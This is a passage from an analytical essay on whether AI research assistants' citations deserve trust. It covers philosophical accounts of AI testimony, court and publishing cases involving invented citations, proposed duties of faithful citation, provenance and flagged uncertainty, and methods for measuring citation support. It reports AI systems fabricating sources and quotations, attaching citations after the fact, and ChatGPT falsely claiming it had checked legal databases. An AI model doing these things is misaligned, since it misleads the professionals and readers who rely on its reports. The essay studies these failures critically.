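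By this test, one cited answer can contain both kinds. An exact quotation is the source's testimony, carried by a machine as the phone carries the brother's message. The paraphrase next to it is AI-testimony, because the wording is new and no person chose it. This distinction is a further reason to hold quotation marks to a stricter standard, since readers take them to mean that the words are a person's. But it does not settle when it is reasonable to believe the paraphrase. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) makes this complaint about technology-based belief, because Freiman did not specify when such belief is justified.

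Iizuka shifts attention from the machine to the user. Someone who accepts an output as it stands treats the source as a testifier, while someone who works out what to believe from it treats the source as an instrument. Iizuka keeps his house clock ten minutes fast, so when it shows 1:55 he believes that it is 1:45. The clock is useful because its error is stable and he knows about it. People can also serve as instruments. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colors reversed. When the man calls the sky yellow, a researcher who knows him well can learn that it is blue. In Iizuka's own work, ChatGPT kept choosing the wrong Japanese word for the philosophical term "reliabilism", and he learned to replace it.

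For users who do take output at face value, Iizuka offers a simple calculation. Let *a* be the share of an assistant's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60 percent of the statements are true and the user judges 90 percent correctly, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93 percent, of the statements the user accepts are true. A careful reader can apparently get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source.

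The result depends heavily on how well the user spots falsehoods. Iizuka recognizes this, and doubts that people's instincts about human speakers carry over to machines. Suppose the user still accepts 90 percent of the true statements but catches only 30 percent of the false ones, because they sound just as good. The share of true beliefs then falls to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or about 66 percent, hardly better than the 60 percent the user would get by believing everything. Citations can restore the user's ability to spot falsehoods, since a user who reads the source no longer has to judge a statement by how it sounds.

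Iizuka's other approach, correcting for known quirks, works better for some citation failures than others. A user who has noticed that an assistant tends to omit qualifications from study results can read "cut car journeys by 12 percent" as a sign that some group made fewer journeys, then check which group. The many users of the same system can also share the quirks they notice. But an invented source has no regular relation to a real one, so users can't correct for it in this way. An update to the model may also change its quirks without warning.

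### Do the usual ways of judging a source still work?

In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus asks what a reader should do on seeing a claim in a chat window, leaving aside whether chatbots testify. He considers five methods people use to assess unfamiliar claims online and finds that nearly all of them work poorly on chatbots. He wrote in 2023 and 2024, and his examples are chatbots that answered without consulting sources.

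One method is to accept claims from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it models how people write and has no independent grasp of what they write about. His example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. It replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. This objection is weaker against an assistant that searches. Magnus himself says that proper citation involves consulting sources and querying library records, and current assistants can do both. But the model still writes the sentence the user reads, and because that sentence may differ from the page the model retrieved, the authority belongs to the page.

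Readers also judge credibility by style. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably learned some physics, but a chatbot can acquire the style without the knowledge. Citations make this problem worse because dense references are among the most recognizable features of scholarly writing.

Judging whether a claim is plausible helps somewhat. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science, it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that answer without knowing the thesis, because two of the three names don't match. But Magnus argues that plausibility is no reason to believe a chatbot's claim, because a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting and guessing. A citation partly makes up for this by letting the reader check whether the source presents a finding, an estimate or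 a speculation, even if the assistant's wording has obscured the difference.

Magnus calls testing a source on what one already knows, and then trusting it on the rest, calibration. Goldman describes scientists doing much the same when they assess colleagues. This works with people because their knowledge seldom ends exactly where the listener's does. ChatGPT, by contrast, could explain inductive risk, a well-known topic, quite well and then get the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis wrong. A scholar who tests an assistant on the famous papers in their own field may therefore overrate it. Opening a random selection of the citations in the answer at hand is a better test, because it samples the claims the scholar intends to use.

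The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots adds little, and he wonders why someone who is going to consult traditional sources anyway should bother with a chatbot. One good reason is that an assistant that cites can find in a minute a report that would have taken the user an afternoon to locate. The user can then read the report, so the assistant saves time even if its summary deserves no trust. However, Magnus expects that people who want a quick answer will often not look beyond the chatbot.

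He ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. A user who has read the Eastmere evaluation can explain why they believe that pass-holders made 12 percent fewer car journeys. The transport authority counted the journeys, so the user's reason does not depend on the assistant.

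## What does an assistant owe a professional who remains responsible for the work?

A professional who publishes an error cannot pass the blame to the AI tool that produced it. Broadcasters, press regulators and courts all take this position, though they differ over who must answer for the error. They have said much less about what the tool should have given the professional.

### Who answers for an error

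The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) regulates much of the British press under the Editors' Code of Practice. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, its standards policy officer, Elizabeth Steigenberger, writes that the Code applies to all published content, whatever tools were used to produce it, and that the publisher is always responsible. The Code covers misleading attribution, so a false quotation can breach it however the error arose.

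The BBC also requires a senior editorial figure to be "responsible and accountable" for overseeing any AI in use, according to an unofficial website's copy of *Section 3*, the accuracy section of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines. That editor should take advice from the BBC's Editorial Policy team before deciding to deploy the AI. *Broadcast* reports a similar rule for independent producers. The editor is therefore responsible for the choice of tool as well as its output, and needs some evidence of how often the tool fails.

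American courts hold whoever signed a document responsible for it. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, over briefs that contained nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. Law graduates without a license had written the legal arguments, the firm said it had banned AI, and neither lawyer had read the cases. The court accepted none of this as an excuse. It explained that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whoever or whatever drafted it, and that it was not punishing the use of AI. It ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must declare in each filing whether they used generative AI. The court said the penalty was severe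 because the pair had repeatedly given false explanations, and that an honest early disclosure might have led to a lighter one.

Other courts have been less sure what to do. Rodriguez (2026) reviews decisions under Rule 11, which allows federal courts to sanction lawyers for improper filings, and finds that the courts' inconsistent approach has failed to deter such filings. In September 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals struck a brief that cited four nonexistent cases but said its power to impose sanctions was unclear, according to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*.

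Several cases from 2026 are a reason to think that an assistant owes the professional more than a plausible draft, even though the professional has to check it anyway.

### What checkers caught and what they missed

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, supplied six lawyers for a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. A local lawyer on their side used AI on a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. The opposing lawyers pointed out in their response that some cited sources did not exist, some quotations did not appear in the sources given, and some real cases did not support the argument. The plaintiff's lawyers called these complaints quibbling and filed a reply with more misquotations. They later submitted corrected papers, but Judge Andrew Gordon found that the amended motion "still contained AI hallucinations". Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers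 Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), a commentary hostile to the group, quotes his order at length.

Both the local lawyer and an NCOSE lawyer said the NCOSE team was supposed to double-check the citations. The team had been asked to review the draft reply but had not read the opposing brief, which listed the errors. The judge struck the faulty filings and refused to put all the blame on the local lawyer.

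Sethi's attempted correction in *LNU v. Blanche* failed in a different way. He replaced the nonexistent "Lay v. Holder" with a real case, *Lai v. Holder*, and cited it for a rule about corroboration from witnesses who cannot appear in person. The Ninth Circuit found that *Lai* did not discuss the weight of such testimony, so the new citation did not support the rule.

In October 2025 KPMG published *Total Experience*, a consulting report on how companies were using "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the firm withdrew *Total Experience* after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

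GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks each of the report's 45 references. Five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or an invented detail, and 12 were too vague for GPTZero to match with confidence. GPTZero sells software for finding false references, so it has an interest in the result, but the *Financial Times* verified its findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*.

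GPTZero also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claims attached to them, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. By its labels, only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. A checker who looked only at titles and links would have approved four citations that needed correcting because the sources did not fully support the claims. One source, cited in a case study of the Dutch telecom company KPN, used the word "agents" to refer to people.

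It is unclear what KPMG checked before publication. According to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, a spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to validate content and verify independent sources. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that an AI research tool was responsible and suspects that nobody double-checked the tool's work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

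Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, as he describes in *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026). Dead links, false document identifiers and quotations without a source were easy to catch. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked him about a quotation from an anonymous researcher. Rosenbaum later found that 26 quotations did not hold up, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said.

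Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he believes that it reworded some quotations during editing. If so, his research notes could have been correct, and only comparing the final text with the original sources would have revealed the changes. He accepts responsibility for the errors, but his explanation also defends his own conduct, and he does not show how each error arose.

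These cases support part of the developer's argument. An assistant cannot relieve the professional of the duty to check, and someone who had opened the sources would have caught many of these errors. But that duty is of little use when checking is impractical. A KPMG manager would have struggled to verify 12 references that GPTZero's expert could not trace. The assistant is also better placed to get a citation right, because it can compare a sentence with the page while it has the page open, whereas the user must first find the page and read it.

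It is also easy to foresee that some users won't check. *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that one lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints" and filed it with invented quotations. Even a firm with careful policies can fail to check. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell admitted its staff had not followed its AI rules on an emergency motion, after opposing lawyers found the errors.

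Finally, one person's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. The law graduates at Sethi's firm owed him accurate citations, although only he had signed the briefs.

### The three duties

If an assistant owes the user something, the duty has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether an answer meets it. The outsider may need a record of what the assistant searched for and opened, but should not have to guess what the model "intended".

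**Faithful citation.** Newsrooms keep a claim within what its source supports and reproduce quotations exactly. The assurance view of testimony explains why. If the source makes a weaker claim than the one attributed to it, the reader is relying on an assurance that nobody gave. The assistant should therefore cite only real sources that support the claim as worded, and quote them exactly. Even one claim with a bad citation breaches this duty. When a sentence combines facts from two sources, the assistant should show which source supports which part.

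The rule for quotations applies even when the words are real and only the source is wrong. Sethi quoted a sentence about adverse credibility findings and attributed it to *Kamalthas*, but it came from another case. The Ninth Circuit held that it made no difference that the sentence was real or that *Kamalthas* generally supported the point. A reader who opens *Kamalthas* won't find the sentence and won't know where to look next.

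**Provenance.** Newsrooms go back to the original source and do not count several copies of one report as several sources. Hardwig argues that laypeople must rely on evidence that only an expert has. If so, they need to know who that expert is, and copies can hide this. The assistant should therefore cite the page it actually used. If that page repeats another source, the assistant should name the original and state whether it opened it. The assistant breaks this duty if it cites a source it found only after writing the claim, even when the source supports the claim, or if it presents three rewrites of one press release as independent confirmation.

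KPMG's report shows how a missing step can cause trouble. It said that 55 percent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, attributing the claim to "KPMG research", and other publications repeated the figure. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, found that 71 percent considered AI "a top investment priority". GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation, and the slightly different wording could be part of it. But an assistant could cite one of the later articles accurately and still leave the user unaware that the figure differs from the one in KPMG's survey.

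Reuters expects its journalists to tell readers what they have not confirmed. On the anti-reductionist view, people may believe what they are told until they meet a reason for doubt. An assistant often finds such reasons during its search, such as two sources that disagree or a search that finds nothing, but the user cannot see them in the finished answer. The assistant should therefore mark each claim for which it found no source, found conflicting sources, saw only an extract or summary, or drew the conclusion itself, and should say which of these applies. A search record can show whether these conditions hold, whereas the model's confidence is much harder to establish.

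A general warning that AI can make mistakes does not meet this duty, because the user still doesn't know which claims to doubt. Rosenbaum disclosed in his acknowledgments that he had used AI, but that did not direct anyone to the 26 quotations. One example in KPMG's report appeared to rely on a Japanese railway company's 2019 press release, which did not mention AI. An assistant looking for AI agents in that release should have reported that it found no evidence of them. The Ninth Circuit likewise expected Rounds to admit uncertainty, which it considered part of candor. Rounds had told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

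These duties do not require a lead to be true or confirmed, so they are not too strict for a journalist who only wants a first lead. Reporters follow up tips from unreliable people all the time. An assistant can pass on an anonymous forum post if it describes it as one, and it can leave the original source untraced if it says so. Even at this stage, it should not invent a source or a quotation. An invented source wastes the journalist's time, and an invented quotation looks ready to print, as the false Poilievre quotation did.

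### Does the duty fall on the software or its developer?

What an assistant "owes" a professional is the standard its answers should meet. Software can't strictly owe anyone anything, because it can't pay a fine or stand by its word as a person does. The duty to meet the standard falls mainly on the developer, who decides how much of a page reaches the model, whether the system compares quotations with their sources, and what record it keeps of each search.

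The developer does not see each answer before the user does, so it resembles a thermometer maker, who can vouch for the device but not for every reading. It is reasonable to expect the developer to build in these safeguards, measure how often they fail, publish the results and fix known problems. One bad citation means that an answer fell short, but it isn't enough to show that the developer was careless. An organization that gives the assistant to its staff has its own duty to choose a suitable tool and allow time for checking.

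A German court has held Google responsible for particular false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to a Techdirt post that quotes a summary of the ruling, the Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and ordered Google to stop making these claims. The court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and had made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, which makes it easier to see why the court held Google responsible. But this was a temporary injunction from one regional court, and it protected the businesses named in the summaries. The court did not decide what Google would owe a journalist who relied on one.

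### Source, junior researcher or instrument?

The less a professional checks the assistant's work, the more strictly the duties apply. A professional who checks every claim can tolerate more mistakes than one who checks a sample, and one who relies on the assistant without checking needs evidence about the whole system.

| | Faithful citation | Provenance | Flagged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
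| **Source to be checked** | Sources must exist and quotations must be exact; some loose paraphrases are tolerable | A link to the page used is enough to begin | Useful for deciding what to check first |
| **Junior researcher** | Every citation should be faithful, because the reviewer may not open them all | The notes should show what the assistant opened and what it took from elsewhere | Every known doubt should be in the notes |
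| **Calibrated instrument** | The failure rate must be known and low enough for the task | Records must allow later audits | Tests must show how often the flags are right |

The source model is the safest for the user, but a newsroom would consider an assistant a poor source because it rarely has first-hand knowledge. Under this model, the assistant can suggest where to look, and the professional then relies on what they find there. Errors mostly waste time, but if they waste too much, the assistant is no better than an ordinary search engine.

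Lawyers often prefer to compare an assistant to a junior colleague. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that a lawyer should review AI work as a good senior partner reviews an associate's. A partner does not usually repeat all the research, so accurate notes matter a great deal. The comparison is limited because a partner gets to know an associate's weaknesses, and the associate has a career to protect and can usually recall which cases they read. An assistant's false citation may also be as polished as a correct one, so the reviewer can't use sloppy work as a warning sign. Rosenbaum's editors had this problem. Calling something a review also doesn't mean that anyone checked the citations. Sethi and Rounds told the court that they did not normally vet the citations in their writers' briefs.

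A user who treats the assistant as an instrument relies on earlier tests instead of checking each output, just as people trust a thermometer because tests have established its error under known conditions. An assistant would need similar tests for the kind of question and source involved, and new ones after any update that changed its behavior. The required accuracy is also high. If 98 percent of an assistant's citations are faithful and errors occur independently, a report with 45 citations has a 0.98<sup>45</sup>, or about 40 percent, chance of containing no bad ones. For a 95 percent chance, about 99.9 percent of citations would have to be faithful.

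The BBC uses something close to the instrument model for some tasks and the junior model for others. Its *Guidance* on AI allows high-level oversight of a recommendation engine but expects people to engage with the detailed output when AI analyzes data for a journalistic project. The Ninth Circuit gives lawyers no such choice, because whoever signs a brief must read every authority in it. For most published research, the junior model seems the best fit, provided the reviewer opens the source for every quotation and for anything important.

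### Broader requirements for trustworthy agents

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, asks for considerably more than good citations. It concerns AI systems that pursue knowledge with little human input and affect what people come to know. Drawing on Hardwig and others, it holds that a trustworthy source must be honest as well as competent. It leaves open whether AI can have justified beliefs and judges AI by its behavior.

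Their first requirement is demonstrable competence. Before developers deploy an agent in a specialized role, it should meet agreed thresholds in tests, which experts might supervise. It should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why a debate exists. Tests should also show whether it keeps up with events. For example, an agent that learns of a new pope should revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views where necessary. Agents should also be able to assess the reliability of other AI agents that give them information.

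The researchers also require "falsifiability", meaning that users must be able to test a conclusion and prove it wrong. On request, the agent should provide an audit trail of its evidence, tools and criteria for vetting sources. It should also be able to explain how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. Unlike a faithful citation, the audit trail could also show why the assistant left some studies out.

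But an audit trail can be made up after the fact. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. A log the software keeps automatically is better evidence of which pages the assistant opened, though it can't show how those pages affected the answer.

Their remaining requirement for agents is "epistemically virtuous" behavior, which includes avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge, looking for contrary evidence and revising beliefs in response. This requirement largely overlaps with flagged uncertainty but adds a duty to look for reasons to doubt a claim. A fact-checker does this when she asks a second expert about a claim that the writer's notes already support.

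Marchal and colleagues also want technical systems to support all this. Agents would carry secure credentials showing who developed them and which model they run on, cryptographic signatures would record where content came from, and standard logs would preserve exchanges between agents. The paper warns that such records could expose people to surveillance, a serious risk for a journalist with a confidential source. It also calls for the public to help decide what level of error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law. The paper sets no level itself and tests no system against the framework, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting a pass mark.

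An assistant that supplied all this information with every answer would be tiresome to use. Marchal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may ignore complex explanations, or trust a system more just because it offers one. They suggest interfaces that let users open more detail when they want it. An assistant can fulfill the three duties without taking up much of the first screen. For example, it could write that car journeys among Eastmere's pass-holders were 12 percent lower than in the year before, link to the transport authority's evaluation, and add that it had read only the summary. The search log and the relevant passage could sit behind a link, but the note about the summary should stay next to the claim because it may affect whether the user relies on the figure.

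## How is it measured whether a source supports a claim?

A program can test whether a link opens and whether a quotation appears word for word on the linked page. Support is harder to test because it requires reading the source, as a magazine's fact-checker does for each statement. Researchers who evaluate AI assistants may have thousands of claim-citation pairs to check, so they usually have another AI model do this. The person or model that judges support is called the verifier, and two verifiers can give the same answers very different scores.

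### From an answer to a set of judgments

Evaluators first split the answer into claims. Some treat each sentence as one claim, while others break sentences into smaller statements. Either way, a claim has to make sense by itself. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that says "he was 25 years old". Before checking this against a source, the evaluator has to use the conversation to fill in the full claim, which is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

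The next step is to decide which claims need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, has a model do this by following written instructions. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, such as a number, a result or a comparison. It doesn't need one if it is a transition, restates the question or sums up claims that already have citations. A sentence that needs a citation and lacks one scores zero. Hirsch and colleagues use a similar test.

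Without this step, an evaluation can reward useless citations. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", the part the user had asked about.

The evaluator then fetches the source, and the verifier needs all of it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide each passage into overlapping windows and count a claim as supported if any window supports it. They warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

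The verifier also has to check each claim against the source the assistant cited for it. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants for cryptocurrency analysts, instead compares each claim with everything the assistant retrieved. It labels a claim "exact" if a retrieved item states it, "derived" if it follows from retrieved items by simple reasoning, and "fabricated" if nothing retrieved supports it. This is a good way to find invented claims, but a claim can pass even if its link leads to the wrong page.

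Finally, the verifier judges whether the source supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues suggest asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the words "According to the source" followed by the claim. This test allows some inference. A page that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, provided that both mean the theatrical editions. But the sentence "According to the evaluation, free bus travel cut car journeys in Eastmere by 12 percent" fails the test, because the figure was only for pass-holders.

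### Citation recall and precision

Suppose an assistant gives this five-sentence answer about Eastmere:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eastmere has offered residents free bus passes since 2023. | Council notice | The notice supports it |
| 2. Among pass-holders, car journeys were 12 percent lower than in the year before. | Evaluation; news article | The evaluation supports it; the article doesn't mention car journeys |
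| 3. Passenger numbers rose by a fifth, and more buses ran late. | Evaluation | The evaluation supports the rise but not the delays |
| 4. The passes cost the town £2 million a year. | None | It needs a source |
| 5. Taken together, these findings give a mixed picture. | None | It needs no source |

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that their cited sources fully support:

citation recall = fully supported claims / claims that need a source = 2/4 = 50 percent.

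Sentences 1 and 2 count as supported, while 3 and 4 do not. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support to the claim they are attached to:

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations = 3/4 = 75 percent.

Only the news article contributes nothing. The evaluation counts twice because the assistant cited it twice. Its partial support for sentence 3 counts toward precision but not recall.

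*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60. The separate figures are more useful to a professional because low recall means the user has to find sources for many claims, while low precision means many of the links waste time.

Small changes in the counting rules can change both recall and precision. If every sentence needed a source, including the fifth, recall would fall to 2/5, or 40 percent. If the evaluator split sentence 3 into two claims, recall would rise to 3/5, or 60 percent. If the verifier counted only full support, precision would be 50 percent. The names of the measures also vary. Eswaran and colleagues use "citation preciseness" to mean the share of claims that carry any citation, whether or not it supports them.

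### History: AIS and ALCE

The "According to the source" test comes from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework by Rashkin and colleagues. Trained annotators decided whether a statement was understandable and, if so, whether the source supported it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures.

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two later methods that automate this judgment. AutoAIS replaces the annotators with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. AttrScore is a language model trained to give finer-grained labels, including one for a source that contradicts the claim.

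Citation recall and precision became standard automatic measures through ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). According to *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), ALCE's recall covers all sentences in a response, so it corresponds to the 40 percent in the Eastmere example. ALCE's judgments matched those of human annotators 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. Its NLI model couldn't detect partial support, and about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were useful. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people applied both measures to search engines such as Bing Chat.

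### Did the assistant use the source?

A verifier compares a claim with a source, but this doesn't show whether the assistant took the claim from the source or added the citation afterward. To find out, researchers change what the assistant reads and see how it responds.

Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of this kind. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer stays the same.

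The second test used Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite sources. The researchers took short phrases from the model's answers, inserted them into other documents and asked the same questions again. When a new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 57 percent of the time if it had earlier considered that document relevant but not cited it, and 12 percent of the time if the document was random.

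Khan and Bhuyan, whose Heath Ledger example came from repeating this test on a smaller model, added a control. They subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same document without the planted words. That rate was zero for documents the model had not originally cited, because removing the words restored the original input. The model followed the planted words for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0 percent, on a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia. The rates were 9.1 and 14.8 percent on two other Wikipedia-based sets, but 2.9 percent on a set of ordinary web text.

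Khan and Bhuyan planted words in documents that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. In the control, without the planted words, it cited them 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen documents it already cited. The control therefore showed that the high citation rate was not evidence that the planted words had attracted citations.

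They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on the web text. This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citations.

A planting test measures how easily a decoy can move a citation, not what share of ordinary citations are added after the fact. Even if a citation stays in place, the model could have added it to a fact it remembered. Khan and Bhuyan also did not check by hand how often the model was only following its instruction to answer from the passages, which by then included the planted words.

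Another approach is to remove an important piece of evidence and check whether the model revises its explanation and citations accordingly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applied this test to a system that reviews money-laundering alerts. A version that only retrieved documents scored 0.57, and one that also checked its explanations against hypothetical changes scored 0.76. This test can miss evidence the model used, because the answer may not change if a second document contains the same fact.

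An assistant can use and accurately report every source it cites and still reach a misleading conclusion. A deep research agent's early findings affect what it searches for next, which documents it opens and when it stops. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) therefore treats the documents an agent reads as a biased sample. It estimates each available document's stance, then corrects the average stance using the recorded probability that the agent would select each document. Citation recall and precision can't detect this bias because they cover only the sources the agent cited.

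### The same answers, five verifiers

Goo and colleagues tested how much the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the verifier. They had four open models answer scientific questions using the methods of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without retrieval. Five verifiers then judged whether the cited passages supported the answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 percent under the most lenient verifier to about 18 percent under the strictest. Some of that range comes from differences between the systems, but on identical outputs, changing only the verifier changed the rate by a factor of three to six.

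Goo and colleagues compared three verifiers on 300 cited sentences. The verifiers mostly agreed about which citations were sound but not about which were bad. Of the citations that one verifier flagged, another accepted 60 to 80 percent. The researchers argue that taking a majority vote among unreliable verifiers would not solve this, because there would still be no correct answers to check the result against.

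They therefore tested the verifiers on 208 pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people had already labeled. A verifier's recall on supported pairs, *r*, is the share of supported pairs it accepts, which is a different measure from citation recall. Its specificity, *s*, is the share of unsupported pairs it rejects.

These numbers show how a verifier distorts the result. Let *p* be the true share of unsupported pairs. The verifier correctly flags a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share 1 − *r* of the supported pairs, so the rate it reports is

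*m* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If 10 percent of an assistant's citations were unsupported, AttrScore would classify 14.4 percent as unsupported (0.10 × 0.54 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.144), and GPT-4o would classify 57.8 percent as unsupported (0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.54 = 0.578).

| Verifier | *r* | *s* | Reported rate if the true rate is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (a small specialized model) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 14.4 percent |
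| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 54.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 57.8 percent |
| RAGAS (an evaluation toolkit) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 72.6 percent |
| DeBERTa (an NLI model) | 0.25 | 0.97 | 77.2 percent |

GPT-4o catches nearly all the bad citations, but it also rejects more than half of the good ones. Since most citations in this example are good, most of its errors are false alarms.

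An evaluator who knows *r* and *s* can work backwards to the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − (1 − *r*)) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

For AttrScore this gives (0.144 − 0.10) / 0.44 = 0.10, and for GPT-4o (0.578 − 0.54) / 0.38 = 0.10, so the two estimates now agree. But the correction also magnifies errors. With GPT-4o, an error of one percentage point in *m* changes *p* by about 2.6 points.

The correction works only if *r* and *s* hold for the answers under evaluation, and the SciFact values do not hold here. AttrScore flagged 4.3 percent of the 300 cited sentences, for which the formula gives an impossible true rate of −13 percent. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good citations should flag about 10 percent even when every citation is good, so AttrScore must have accepted a larger share of the good ones here than it did on SciFact, possibly because assistants stay closer to the wording of their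 sources than SciFact's claims do. Goo and colleagues plausibly attribute much of the rise in the reported rates to false alarms, but the SciFact figures cannot show how much of the rise false alarms explain.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of the assistant's own citations and measure *r* and *s* on those. If *r* were 0.97 and *s* were 0.60, for instance, a reported rate of 4.3 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 2.3 percent.

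### A threshold with a guarantee

An evaluator may want to catch particular bad citations instead of correcting the overall rate. Some verifiers score each pair from 0 to 1 on how likely the source is to support the claim. Goo and colleagues use split conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how low a score must be for the pair to go to a human reviewer.

Suppose an evaluator has 99 citations that people have judged unsupported and is willing to miss 10 percent of such citations in future. The evaluator scores all 99 with the verifier and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The evaluator then flags every new citation that scores at or below this threshold.

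If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the rule flags the citation with a probability of at least 90 percent. This holds even if the verifier is poor, but a poor verifier will also flag many more good citations. In the study, a 90 percent target meant flagging about 3 percent of OpenScholar's citations and 6 percent of PaperQA2's.

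The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of 99 examples, so the rule can do worse with one unlucky set. It also covers only how many unsupported citations the rule catches, so a flagged citation may still support its claim, and a claim that its source supports may still be false.

The greatest weakness is that new cases must resemble the old ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using irrelevant passages from the same scientific papers, which were easy to recognize. When they applied it to 71 SciFact claims whose sources were on topic but contradicted the claim, it caught only 37 percent instead of 90 percent. These cases were deliberately hard, and real errors are probably easier to catch than these but harder than the irrelevant passages. Raising the threshold restored the 90 percent rate but would have flagged about 46 percent of the systems' citations.

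Goo and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each system after labeling at least 200 of its flagged citations. A random sample of all its citations would be safer, because the errors a verifier misses are among the citations it did not flag, but it takes more work. If 10 percent of citations are unsupported, an evaluator has to label about 990 to find 99 bad ones.

The same software tries to repair a flagged citation before sending it to a person. It looks for another retrieved passage with similar wording, has the verifier confirm that the passage supports the claim, and moves the link there. The new passage may fully support the claim, but the link is an after-the-fact citation unless the assistant happened to use that passage. Most of the claims that deserved a flag had no better passage to link to.

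### Does a more expensive verifier judge better?

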